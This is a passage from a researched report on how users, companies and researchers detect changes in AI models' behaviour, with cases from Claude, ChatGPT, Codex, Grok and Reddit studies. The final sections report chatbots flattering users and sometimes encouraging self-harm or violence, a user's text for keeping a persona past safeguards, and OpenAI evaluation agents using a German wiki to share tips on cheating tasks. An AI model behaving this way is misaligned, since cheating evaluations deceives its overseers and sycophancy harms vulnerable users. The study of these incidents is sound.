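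*Model output quality* (2025), a series of dated notes on Anthropic's status page, covers much of what happened. One bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August, and its impact grew from 29 August. Another affected Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August. Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September and had resolved both bugs by 5 September. It described them publicly on 9 September, said on 12 September that it had found the root causes, and published a full technical account by 17 September.

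Anthropic's detection lag was about four weeks from the first bug, or about a week from 29 August, when the problem became worse. Users who complained in mid-August were right that something had changed, but most requests at the time were still getting normal answers.

The fault was intermittent even at its peak. InfoQ reports that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Someone who sent one message in that hour had an 84% chance of not encountering it, and could honestly have reported that Claude was working well while a colleague complained.

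Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The full account described three faults in the systems that run the models. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system sometimes selected lower-quality output. Such faults are difficult to catch with an offline evaluation. The model scores as well as ever if the test prompts happen to reach unaffected servers, and an average over many prompts can hide a failure that affects only a few.

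Willison (2025) notes in *Anthropic status* that the company had already reported another bug, which affected two larger models, Opus 4 and 4.1, for 56.5 hours. A user who remembered only that "Claude got worse in August" might therefore have encountered any of several problems. Anthropic nevertheless said that detailed community reports had helped it to "identify and isolate" the bugs, so users supplied some of the evidence for the diagnosis as well as the first warning.

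The spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code followed a similar course, but involved three overlapping changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that users' symptoms depended on when they used the agent and which features they relied on. Anthropic's account shows that its checks failed for a different reason each time.

Lowering the default reasoning level was more a failure of judgement than of detection. Anthropic's tests had found that the new setting made the agent slightly less intelligent but much faster, and the company judged the trade-off worthwhile. When users disagreed, Anthropic added notices and made the selector more visible. Most people still stayed on the default, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. Users had discovered how much the loss of intelligence mattered to them, which the tests did not measure.

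The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of software test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them changed how the agent displayed its reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

Some users also reported reaching their usage limits unusually fast, which seemed unrelated to the agent's forgetfulness. Anthropic believes the same bug caused both. The bug deleted earlier reasoning on every turn, which prevented the system from reusing stored text and made each request take more computation. Someone monitoring only complaints about Claude's intelligence would have missed the reports about usage limits.

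The last fault was the new line in the system prompt that capped the length of the agent's messages. Anthropic released it on 16 April after weeks of internal testing had found no regression. Staff ran a broader set of evaluations only when investigating users' complaints, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

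News coverage did not closely match the timing of the faults. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints in Fortune on 14 April. By then Anthropic had reversed the reasoning default and released a fix for the caching bug, but it had not yet added the harmful line to the prompt. Anyone who tested an up-to-date copy of Claude Code that day would have found none of the three faults, even though the complaints were justified.

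Users' own logs were better evidence than the volume of complaints, but they could only narrow the search for a cause. Stella Laurenzo found a habit of editing first in her session files, which is consistent with both a lower reasoning setting and an agent that keeps losing its earlier reasoning. Anthropic said it could find and fix the problems because people used its private feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples online". It did not say how much came from each, so the contribution of the public posts is as uncertain as it was for GPT-4o.

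### How OpenAI traced the goblins

ChatGPT's increased use of the word "goblin" did little harm, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains its cause in more detail than any of the companies' statements about Grok. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

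Users had described the problem in general terms, and an employee then turned part of that description into something OpenAI could count. The result did not look alarming at the time, and the company did not pursue it further for several months. OpenAI concedes that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time both users and staff noticed. OpenAI grouped responses by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, it used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

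OpenAI then examined the training by comparing answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the goblin versions higher. During training, goblins also became more common in answers written without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as in answers written with it. According to OpenAI, some of the model's own answers, including ones with goblins, became examples for later training, which spread the habit beyond the setting where it was rewarded.

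This is good evidence, though OpenAI does not report the most direct test, which would be retraining the same model without that reward. GPT-5.5 provides some indirect support. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI found many of the words in the model's training examples. Its training had begun before OpenAI identified the cause, so removing the personality in March 2026 came too late for that model.

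OpenAI instead told its programming agent, Codex, not to mention the creatures. Users could read the agent's instructions on their computers, and the public learned from this workaround that OpenAI knew about the goblins. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* recounts that Wired reported on the prohibition on Tuesday 28 April. OpenAI published its explanation the next day, more than five months after it first measured the problem.

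A verbal tic like the repeated mention of goblins is best classed as a minor loss of quality, rather than a value shift or a loss of ability, but its cause is more important. A reward intended for one optional personality changed how the model wrote for users who had not chosen it, and the effect of a reward that favoured an opinion might spread in the same way. An opinion would be harder to find because no single word would identify it.

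### Comparing the cases

Outsiders recognised the two shifts in Grok's replies within about a day, while the losses of quality in Claude took weeks to confirm. Every value shift in this group came from a bot that posts in public, and each was crude enough for one reply to reveal it, so these cases do not show that value shifts are generally easier to see. If a private chatbot began to favour one side of a political dispute slightly more, its users' situation would be more like that of Claude's users in August 2025, with many ambiguous answers and no obvious fault in any of them.

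These cases are also a biased sample. They became known because people complained, journalists wrote about them or a company chose to explain them. When a developer catches a regression before users notice, there may be no public record. The cases therefore show that outsiders can notice a change first, but not how often they do.

In the table, "first" refers to the earliest recognition on record. xAI in particular has published little about what its staff knew and when.

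| Case and start | Type of change | First public sign | Developer's recognition | Disclosure | Who was first | What settled the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on South Africa, 14 May 2025 | Value shift | 14 May | By 15 May | 15 May | Users of X | xAI's statement, which outsiders could not check |
| Grok's antisemitic replies, 7 July 2025 | Value shift | By 8 July | 8 July | After 9 July | Users of X, whom xAI credited | xAI's statement; the role of the published prompt remains unclear |
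| Grok's image edits, late December 2025 | Value shift, combined with a new feature | 20–22 December | Unclear; first official response on 3 January 2026 | Restrictions announced on 14 January, without a cause | Users of X | In part, the Canadian regulator's finding that safeguards were missing |
| Claude's answers, 5 August 2025 | Loss of quality | August | First week of September | 9 September; full account by 17 September | Users | Anthropic's investigation, helped by users' reports |
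| Claude Code, 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026 | Loss of quality | Early March | Investigation from early March; causes found by 20 April | 23 April | Users, although Anthropic had measured a slight loss from the lower reasoning default | Anthropic's examination of its code and tests of its prompt |
| OpenAI's goblins, by November 2025 | Minor loss of quality | November, as complaints about overfamiliarity | November | 29 April 2026 | Users noticed the tone; an employee singled out the words | OpenAI's comparison of rewarded answers |

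## When many users say a model has changed, are they right?

The people who complained about Grok and Claude in 2025 were right, but most complaints that a model has got worse are never investigated. Some of these complaints must be mistaken, because a model can seem to get worse when it has not changed.

### How an unchanged model can seem to get worse

Chance alone can make users think a model has changed. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one day and a poor one the next. Suppose a model fails on 10% of requests and a million people each send it ten requests a week. In any week, about 13,000 of them will get four or more failures. If a few hundred of them post about it, their posts will look like a wave of complaints.

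Fading novelty may have a similar effect. DW reported that when users claimed in July 2023 that GPT-4 had become dumber, OpenAI's Peter Welinder denied it and suggested that people notice more problems the more they use a model. Willison, in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, also thought it more likely that people were noticing more of the flaws. Neither tested the idea, and researchers at Stanford and Berkeley did measure changes in GPT-4's answers that year.

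People also give models harder work over time. Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025, and OpenAI assigned a team to investigate. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small faults but no large one that would explain a steady decline. Developers had been connecting more outside tools to the agent, and more of their sessions used compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that is running out of space and continues from the summary. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session grew. A developer who moved on to longer projects could therefore get worse results from the same model. But the amount of text per session had stayed fairly steady overall, so heavier use can explain only part of the complaints.

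Memory can have a less visible effect. As a chatbot accumulates notes on a user, the same question may reach the model with different surrounding text in June than it did in March.

Small differences in a prompt can also matter a great deal. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, by the maker of the programming tool Aider, reports a test in which one model's score rose from 20% to 61% when the tool asked for edits in a different format. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time* explains that a model may have a capability but not show it in response to a particular prompt. A user who has unknowingly changed how they phrase requests could therefore think the model has lost an ability.

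Finally, complaints make other people look for faults. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who responded to the release of Claude Opus 4.1 by urging others to save screenshots as proof for when Anthropic quietly made it worse. Someone who expects a decline is likely to read an ordinary bad answer as confirmation.

### Why users can be right and still disagree

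Users of the same product may be getting different versions of it. This happened by accident in August 2025, when some of Claude's servers were faulty, and companies do it on purpose when they run A/B tests. If a company gives a worse version to 5% of its users, and 200 users read a complaint about it, about ten of them can confirm the problem, while the other 190 will honestly reply that the model works fine for them.

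Codex had many such differences. During the investigation, OpenAI removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off for particular users, and was removing 80 more. It also found that some of its older hardware gave slightly worse results. The company moved all its employees to the setup that customers used, which suggests that some employees had been using a different one when they saw no problem.

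Updates are also frequent. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* counts five announced updates to ChatGPT and 92 changes to Claude Code in October 2025. A user who says "something changed" is therefore nearly always right. It is much harder to know whether any of the changes caused what the user noticed.

### The "lazy" GPT-4 of late 2023

OpenAI announced a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, on 6 November 2023. Over the following weeks, many users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. Digital Trends' *Here’s why people are saying GPT-4 is getting lazy* reproduces a 28 November post by a user who had asked for a table and received only its first three lines. Semafor's *Has ChatGPT really gotten lazy* describes screenshots from startup founder Matthew Wensing. When he asked for a list of dates, the chatbot suggested another tool. When he asked for about 50 lines of code, it wrote a few examples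 and told him to use them as a template.

The Independent reported that some users suspected OpenAI of shortening answers to save money. Semafor found no evidence of a deliberate strategy, and noted that two OpenAI employees had publicly blamed a known bug for at least some of the cases.

On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's X account, "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional". In a second post, reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, it added that a fault might affect only some prompts and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice it. In another post, quoted by CIO Dive, it explained that separate training runs on the same data can produce models that differ in writing style, refusals and "even political bias".

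The first post does not rule out a change to the model as the cause of the complaints, although The Independent read it that way. The post gives 11 November as the date of the last update, and Wensing and others complained in the weeks after it. That update could therefore explain the complaints without contradicting OpenAI's statement. The post also covered only the model, so the system prompt or the tools could have changed later.

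Users also proposed the "winter break hypothesis", that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December. Rob Lynch, a product manager, tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 477 times with a system prompt that set the date in May, and 477 times with one that set it in December. Willison reports that the answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a 5% difference that chance would almost never produce in samples of this size.

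Reports conflict on whether others could reproduce Lynch's result. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* reports that others did, while CIO Dive reports that some users had trouble doing so. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, the Harvard researcher Ian Arawjo objected that Lynch's statistical test assumes the lengths are normally distributed, and they were not. Arawjo used a different test and found no difference.

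The objection is weaker than it sounds, because with 477 answers in each group the averages are almost normally distributed even if the individual lengths are not. The failed repetitions may also have been too small to detect the difference. BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes one with 80 answers for each month. If Lynch's difference was real and the answers varied as much as his did, a test of that size would miss it more than 40% of the time. However, Lynch used a single prompt, and a 5% difference in length would hardly explain refusals or a table with three lines.

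Aider's test came closer to the users' complaint, because it compared GPT-4 Turbo with the version of GPT-4 from June. The task was to reorganise code in 89 large files without replacing any of it with comments such as "add logic here". In Aider's original format, GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% and the June version 26%. But 28% of the files were too long for the June version, so it succeeded on about 36% of the rest.

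This is some evidence that the newer model was lazier, but the comparison was unfair. Aider had chosen tasks that tended to make GPT-4 Turbo lazy, and the files that the older model could not read were the longest. GPT-4 Turbo also left lazy comments on only 12 of the roughly 71 tasks it failed, so many of its failures had other causes. Aider also found that a prompt with several emotional appeals lowered the scores, which casts doubt on a popular remedy. A user had told OpenAI that the chatbot wrote complete code if he claimed to have no fingers, and Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* stated that such tricks definitely worked.

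On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released an updated GPT-4 Turbo intended to be less lazy (OpenAI, *New embedding models and API updates*, 2024). In early February, Altman wrote that ChatGPT should now be "much less lazy" (Nagpaul, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'*, 2024). The users had therefore described a real fault, but it remains unclear whether it was a regression, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the model that people had used before November.

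### How Reddit reacts to new models

Rahimzadeh and colleagues examined reactions to model releases on a much larger scale, using 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities, covering October 2022 to December 2025. A language model picked out the posts that mentioned particular AI models and labelled each author's attitude as positive, neutral or negative. It agreed with the majority of three human readers on 82% of 150 test posts. For each of 35 releases, the researchers compared equal periods before and after the release date, ranging from 25 days for DeepSeek to 131 for xAI.

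Negative posts outnumbered positive ones by 38% to 20%, and the trend over time differed by company. The negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, and Google's rose by about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% two years later. There was no clear trend for xAI or DeepSeek. OpenAI's models became far more capable over those three years, so attitudes on Reddit are a poor guide to a model's quality.

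Attitudes shifted significantly around 17 of the 35 releases, for quite different reasons.

| Release | Change in negative share (percentage points) | Main subjects of the posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.6, within chance | Advertised voice and video features that users could not yet try |
| GPT-5 | +10.3 | The loss of GPT-4o; worse writing and coding |
| GPT-5.1 | −4.3 | Fewer complaints about GPT-5's launch; some new ones about moderation |
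| Claude 4 | −10.5 | Enthusiasm for Claude Code |
| Claude 4.1 | +6.4 | Declining quality; new weekly usage limits |
| DeepSeek R1 | +16.0 | Errors and outages as new users arrived; censorship |

The largest increase in negative posts followed the release of DeepSeek R1, when the main complaint was that people could not get it to respond. A programme that raised an alarm whenever posts became more negative would have treated this as the worst regression in the study.

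Counting only complaints about declining performance does not show whether users are right. The share of these complaints rose by 6.8 percentage points after Claude 4.1, in a period that included faults Anthropic later confirmed. It rose by 5.6 points after Gemini 2.5, when some users blamed a replacement version Google had introduced six weeks after the launch. The two increases are similar, and the study did not test whether either group of users was right.

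At any time, some users will be complaining that a model has got worse. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, found that 3.0% of 137,154 posts in the main ChatGPT community on Reddit mentioned a recent decline in quality. That is about four posts on an average day, so a handful of complaints a day is no sign of a new fault.

### How to find out what share of complaints is correct

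No published study appears to have measured how often users are right when they complain that a model has changed. Such a study would have to start collecting answers before the complaints appeared. Researchers could send the same few hundred prompts to each major chatbot every day, from many accounts, and keep the complete answers. They would then take a random sample of public complaints, including those that nobody shared, and keep the ones that name a symptom and a date. Graders would look for that symptom in answers from before and after the date, without knowing when the chatbot wrote each answer.

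The graders would also need to check for the same symptoms around randomly chosen dates. These services change so often that some difference would probably turn up near any date, so complaints are informative only if declines occur near them more often than near random dates. With 400 complaints, the estimated share of correct ones would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The companies would have to provide their records of updates and A/B tests, because otherwise the researchers could not tell a mistaken user from one who had received a different version.

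### Signs of a credible wave of reports

Until someone runs such a study, readers have to judge each wave of complaints by its features. A sudden start suggests that users are right, because a faulty update reaches many of them at once, whereas novelty fades at different times for different people. But an announced release also causes sudden complaints, as GPT-4o's did, so a sharp rise is stronger evidence when users had no announcement to react to.

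Users' reports are also more credible when unconnected people describe the same specific symptom. Some Codex users saw the agent switch languages in the middle of an answer, in one case from English to Korean. OpenAI traced this to a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Two independent reports of such an odd failure are better evidence than fifty replies to a viral post agreeing that the model feels dumber, because the people replying learned what to look for from the post.

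With full transcripts, others can check whether a long conversation or an unusual request explains the result. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, someone replied to the complaint by asking the user to reproduce the problem in a new chat, which would rule out the earlier conversation as a cause, and to send the session's identifier. For the Codex complaints, OpenAI's engineers could trace reported sessions to the exact hardware that had run them.

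The strongest sign that users are right is that strangers can reproduce the fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer johnzfitch, describes a fault that OpenAI's investigation of Codex had missed. From 1 October 2025, the agent removed settings that some programs need in order to find fast mathematical software. Those programs still ran, but much more slowly and without an error message. The fault began too late to explain the complaints from September, but it affected some users throughout the investigation. On 8 January 2026, johnzfitch posted the cause and a short test that others could run. A calculation that took 2.71 seconds with the fault took 0.24 seconds without it. OpenAI accepted a fix the next day, 100 days after the faulty release.

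## How does trace ethnography reconstruct what a model did?

The short test that johnzfitch posted settled one complaint about Codex because anyone could run it. Complaints about a model's values seldom come with such a test. If a chatbot praises a reckless plan, the model may have changed, or the user may have coaxed it into the praise over forty messages. To tell which, someone has to read the whole exchange and know how the record of it was made.

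Trace ethnography is qualitative research that reconstructs conduct from the records it leaves behind. Researchers developed the method on Wikipedia, long before chatbots were common. *Trace Ethnography* (Geiger and Ribes, 2011) describes it as a combination of participant observation, in which a researcher joins the group under study, and the detailed data in logs.

### How Wikipedia's volunteers banned a vandal

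Wikipedia stores every version of every page, with the time of each edit, the account or network address it came from and often a short summary. Geiger and Ribes used these records to follow the banning of one anonymous vandal. Vaseva's reading notes, *Add notes on "Banning of a vandal"*, quote their 2010 account at length.

Several volunteers each handled part of the problem. Some used Huggle, a program that ranks recent edits by how suspicious they are and lets a volunteer undo an edit and warn its author with one click. One of the vandal's edits appeared in many volunteers' queues at once because Huggle prioritizes large deletions by anonymous users who have already been warned. When a volunteer reported the vandal to the administrators, Huggle attached three edits that earlier warnings had marked as vandalism. Administrators generally wait for four warnings before they block anyone. Huggle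 showed one administrator that a report existed and offered a temporary block, and a bot later removed a leftover report.

Geiger and Ribes pieced together the sequence of events from the vandal's edits, the warnings, the reports and the block. The full sequence wasn't recorded on any single page, and the volunteers didn't need to know all of it. Many of the edit summaries contained short codes that Geiger and Ribes had at first ignored as meaningless. To decode them, they read Wikipedia's documentation, watched which users left which codes and tried the tools themselves. They could then tell that a stern warning had been issued with one click in a program, and that the next volunteer used the number attached to it to decide how to act.

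Trace ethnography recovers only what the platform recorded. Wikipedia's logs, for example, could not show why the site had settled on four warnings or what the volunteers thought of the rule.

### Why the records need interpreting

A newcomer can misread even a very short record. *Trace Ethnography* (Geiger, 2016) gives the example of the tag "db-a7". An editor adds it to nominate a Wikipedia article for fast deletion, and an administrator who agrees can then delete the article without discussion. Any editor except the article's creator may remove the tag. Geiger knew this because he had been on both sides of such nominations. His adviser, who had never edited Wikipedia in this way, found the same records practically illegible.

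Even a large set of logged edits can be misread. In March 2013, a program called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots on the English Wikipedia in about 20 days. It was removing links that a new central database had made redundant, and Wikipedia's approval group for bots had agreed to the job beforehand. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) showed this in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* by looking up the discussions behind the edits. A well-publicised earlier paper, *Even Good Bots Fight*, had treated such reversals as conflict, and by that measure Addbot's edits were the largest bot conflict on record.

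They then combined reading with counting. Across seven languages, they found 924,945 cases in which one bot had undone another's edit. In articles, the median delay was 62 days, much longer than would be expected if the bots were fighting, and in the English edition 93% of the reversals drew no response. The researchers read cases from the extremes and the middle of these distributions until they recognised a type, such as the removal of old links. They wrote a text pattern to find that type in the edit summaries, checked a random sample of the matches by hand, and repeated the process on the cases that remained unclassified. Anyone who monitors AI agents could use the same procedure, for example to investigate whether a sudden rise in the number of files an agent deletes came from a change in the model or from a clean-up that the project's owners had ordered.

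Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* that ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree rather than a single thread. A new branch starts whenever the user edits an earlier message or asks for another answer. The export also contains messages that the user never saw but that can influence the reply. A researcher who reads only one branch could mistake an alarming answer for a typical one when the user had requested six answers and continued from the worst.

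Crowston, Osterlund and Jackson argue in *The Hermeneutics of Trace Data* that interpreting trace data correctly requires a deep understanding of the system that captured it. They also warn against combining evidence from different times if the thing under study may have changed in between. A researcher looking for a behavioural regression is studying just such a change, so they have to check that the platform recorded the same things before and after it.

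Geiger also thinks "ethnography" is probably the wrong word when a computer generates the records automatically and the people involved don't rely on them. Programmers who coordinate their work through GitHub clearly rely on its records. Most private chatbot conversations don't involve that kind of reliance, so a study of them is better described as qualitative coding that uses some practices from trace ethnography.

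### The steps for model transcripts

If researchers suspect that a chatbot has become more likely to approve when people say they have stopped taking prescribed medication, they could adapt the method as follows.

1. **Choose a site.** A forum for people with one illness will contain more relevant exchanges than a general forum about chatbots, though its members may prompt the model differently.
2. **Learn its conventions.** The researchers read, and if possible take part, until they can recognise a joke, a dare or a habit of posting only the last answer.
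3. **Collect whole threads.** They save the earlier turns, the date, the model's name and the replies from other users, since posts can disappear.
4. **Write a narrative of each episode.** It covers what the user asked, how the chatbot answered at each turn, where its position moved and what the user did next. The writer marks anything that is a guess.
5. **Code the episodes.** A code is a label with a written rule. "Endorses stopping medication" might include any statement that the decision was good, but exclude sympathy followed by advice to see a doctor.
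6. **Compare cases.** The researchers match similar requests from before and after the suspected change, and the coders work without seeing the dates.
7. **Seek counterexamples.** They look for old answers that endorsed the decision and new ones that objected. Each one either sharpens the rule or weakens the claim.
8. **Check agreement.** A second person applies the codes without seeing the first person's decisions.

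Counting how often the two coders agree is not enough, because they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of items on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance, given how often each of them uses the code. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two coders judge 100 answers:

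| | Coder B: endorses | Coder B: does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: endorses** | 14 | 6 |
| **Coder A: does not** | 6 | 74 |

The coders agree on 14 + 74 = 88 answers, so p₀ is 0.88. Each coder applied the label to 20% of the answers. If they had applied it at random, both would have applied it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both would have withheld it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

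Coders who labelled answers at random would have agreed 68% of the time, which is why 88% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.63. The 12 disagreements are worth rereading, since they often expose a gap in the rule. A high kappa shows that two people can apply the rule in the same way, but they may still share a mistake, for instance if both have learned from a viral screenshot what a bad answer looks like.

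### Nineteen people's delusional spirals

Moore and colleagues applied most of these steps to "delusional spirals", long exchanges in which a chatbot encourages or helps build a user's false beliefs. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed people who felt a chatbot had harmed them and let them upload their logs. More logs came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for such people. Journalists referred some participants after investigating the events described in their logs. The team left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or contained no sign of delusion. That left 19 people, 4,761 conversations and 391,562 messages.

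Five researchers developed the codes by reading samples of the logs and three complete ones, noting recurring themes, and comparing these themes with psychiatric questionnaires and known types of delusion. They started with 53 codes and reduced them to 28 over repeated rounds of discussion and trial coding. The codes cover flattery, romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, the user's mental health, and talk of suicide or violence. An LLM judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, applied the codes to the whole collection. For each code, it read a message along with the three before it and scored the match from 0 to 10. The cutoff was usually seven, but some codes, including those about harm, required a nine.

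More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. This is a correlation, and romantic messages may simply come from people who were already more absorbed.

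The most serious findings concern users who expressed suicidal or violent thoughts. Two researchers checked every message that the judge had flagged for either, and confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, with 33.3% in a chart and 17% in the text. The lower figure may be a mistake, because the chart gives almost the same percentage for cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

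Close reading also found behaviour that researchers might not have thought to count. One user asked the chatbot for a ritual text that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted the text into one conversation after another and revised it. The chatbot told the user that the text had caused "emergent behavior". Another user was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play one of the characters and fell in love with it. These episodes suggest that a spiral can develop when the user carries the persona from one conversation to the next, so that each conversation starts where the last one ended. A test made of single questions would not detect this pattern.

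The percentages are much less reliable than the categories. On a test set of 560 messages, the LLM judge's kappa with the majority of three human coders was 0.566, and the humans' agreement with one another was 0.613 on Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two coders. Half of the test messages were ones the judge had selected as matches, and the other half were random. In the random half, the judge applied a code 49 times and the human majority 25 times, so some of the published shares are probably too high. Agreement also varied between codes, and the judge's kappa was only 0.08 for the code that marks a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities.

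Even with better coding, these figures would not be rates for ChatGPT's users in general. Everyone in the study had reported harm, and the team removed logs without delusions, so the sample leaves out nearly all ordinary use. Two of the 19 people also wrote or received almost half of the messages. The team does not present the codes as a way to distinguish delusional conversations from others, and recommends using the automatic tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read.

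The study also describes how the models behaved, not whether their behaviour changed. Where the logs identified the model, 81% of messages involved GPT-4o and 11.8% GPT-5. Moore and colleagues found sycophancy and delusional content with both, but had too little data to say whether the models differed. For nine people, they could not tell which model had answered.

Researchers can still use the categories to look for a change later. *DelusionEval* (2026) turned 16 of the codes into a test for newer chatbots. The test has a chatbot continue 677 conversation histories from 18 users who reported such spirals, and an LLM judge decides whether the behaviour recurs. Current chatbots still showed the behaviour. A developer could run the same histories on each new version and compare the results, which was not possible with the original logs.

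### Consent when the record is already public

Moore and colleagues had approval from an ethics board, and participants or, in some cases, family members chose to share the logs. One of the people in the logs died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Software replaced names, email addresses and phone numbers with invented ones, and the team is not releasing the logs in full. Withholding the full logs protects the participants and their families, but it also prevents outsiders from rereading the conversations and challenging the coding.

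Researchers usually study public traces without asking the users for permission. University ethics boards in the United States often exempt research on records that anyone can read, reasoning that the material is already public. That reasoning became weaker for chatbots in the summer of 2025, when people found thousands of ChatGPT conversations through Google searches, some of them about health or family troubles. The users had created share links and ticked an option that made the chats discoverable, but many seem not to have understood what the option did. OpenAI soon withdrew it. A researcher who had downloaded those pages could have held public records that their authors had never knowingly published.

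Trace ethnography adds a privacy risk because it joins scattered records into a story. Ten harmless posts may together reveal where someone works and what illness they have. Removing the name helps little if the report quotes a post word for word, since a reader can search for the quote and find the author. Researchers can paraphrase, combine details from several people or ask permission before quoting. They can also leave out conversations that look private, but they then lose some evidence, probably the most informative kind, because people write most freely when they think nobody else is reading.

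### The agents on a German wiki

Geiger's condition, that participants themselves rely on the traces, held in an unusual case in 2026. DseWiki, a 25-year-old German wiki about programming that anyone can edit, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. AI agents made more than 15,000 edits there in May and June, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*.

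*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was evaluating these agents on set tasks, not using them to serve users, and that they used the wiki as a message board to exchange tips on cheating. Each agent could read what the others had posted and act on it, much as Wikipedia's volunteers acted on one another's warnings. Someone reading the posts in order could therefore follow how the agents coordinated.

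The wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, so someone had noticed a problem within weeks of the first posts in May. The problem was not more widely recognised until late August, when a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective found the edits. Their findings became public on 4 September. Their detection lag was about three to four months, although every post had been public throughout.

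The researchers suspected OpenAI partly because roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and about 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses. Neither fact was conclusive, because anyone can choose such a name on the site and many other customers use Azure. OpenAI itself confirmed the suspicion.

Outside researchers may have been the first to disclose the episode but not the first to notice it. Nolan writes that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI web addresses visited the wiki. The Nightingale researchers took this as a sign that staff had found the posts and shut the agents down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet.

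According to *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* (Bonifacic, 2026), OpenAI said on 4 September that it was investigating. The company later confirmed the incident and described it as misalignment (the agents had not followed human intentions), similar to cases it had already disclosed. It denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, and did not say when it had learned of the posts. It argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such incidents, and promised its own framework.

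Within hours of the first report, others were using its data to find more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases the earlier agents had used. He and other volunteers traced likely activity to at least 14 websites. Most had only a handful of posts, and the volunteers could seldom tell which company ran the agents. Much of the activity remained unconfirmed, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

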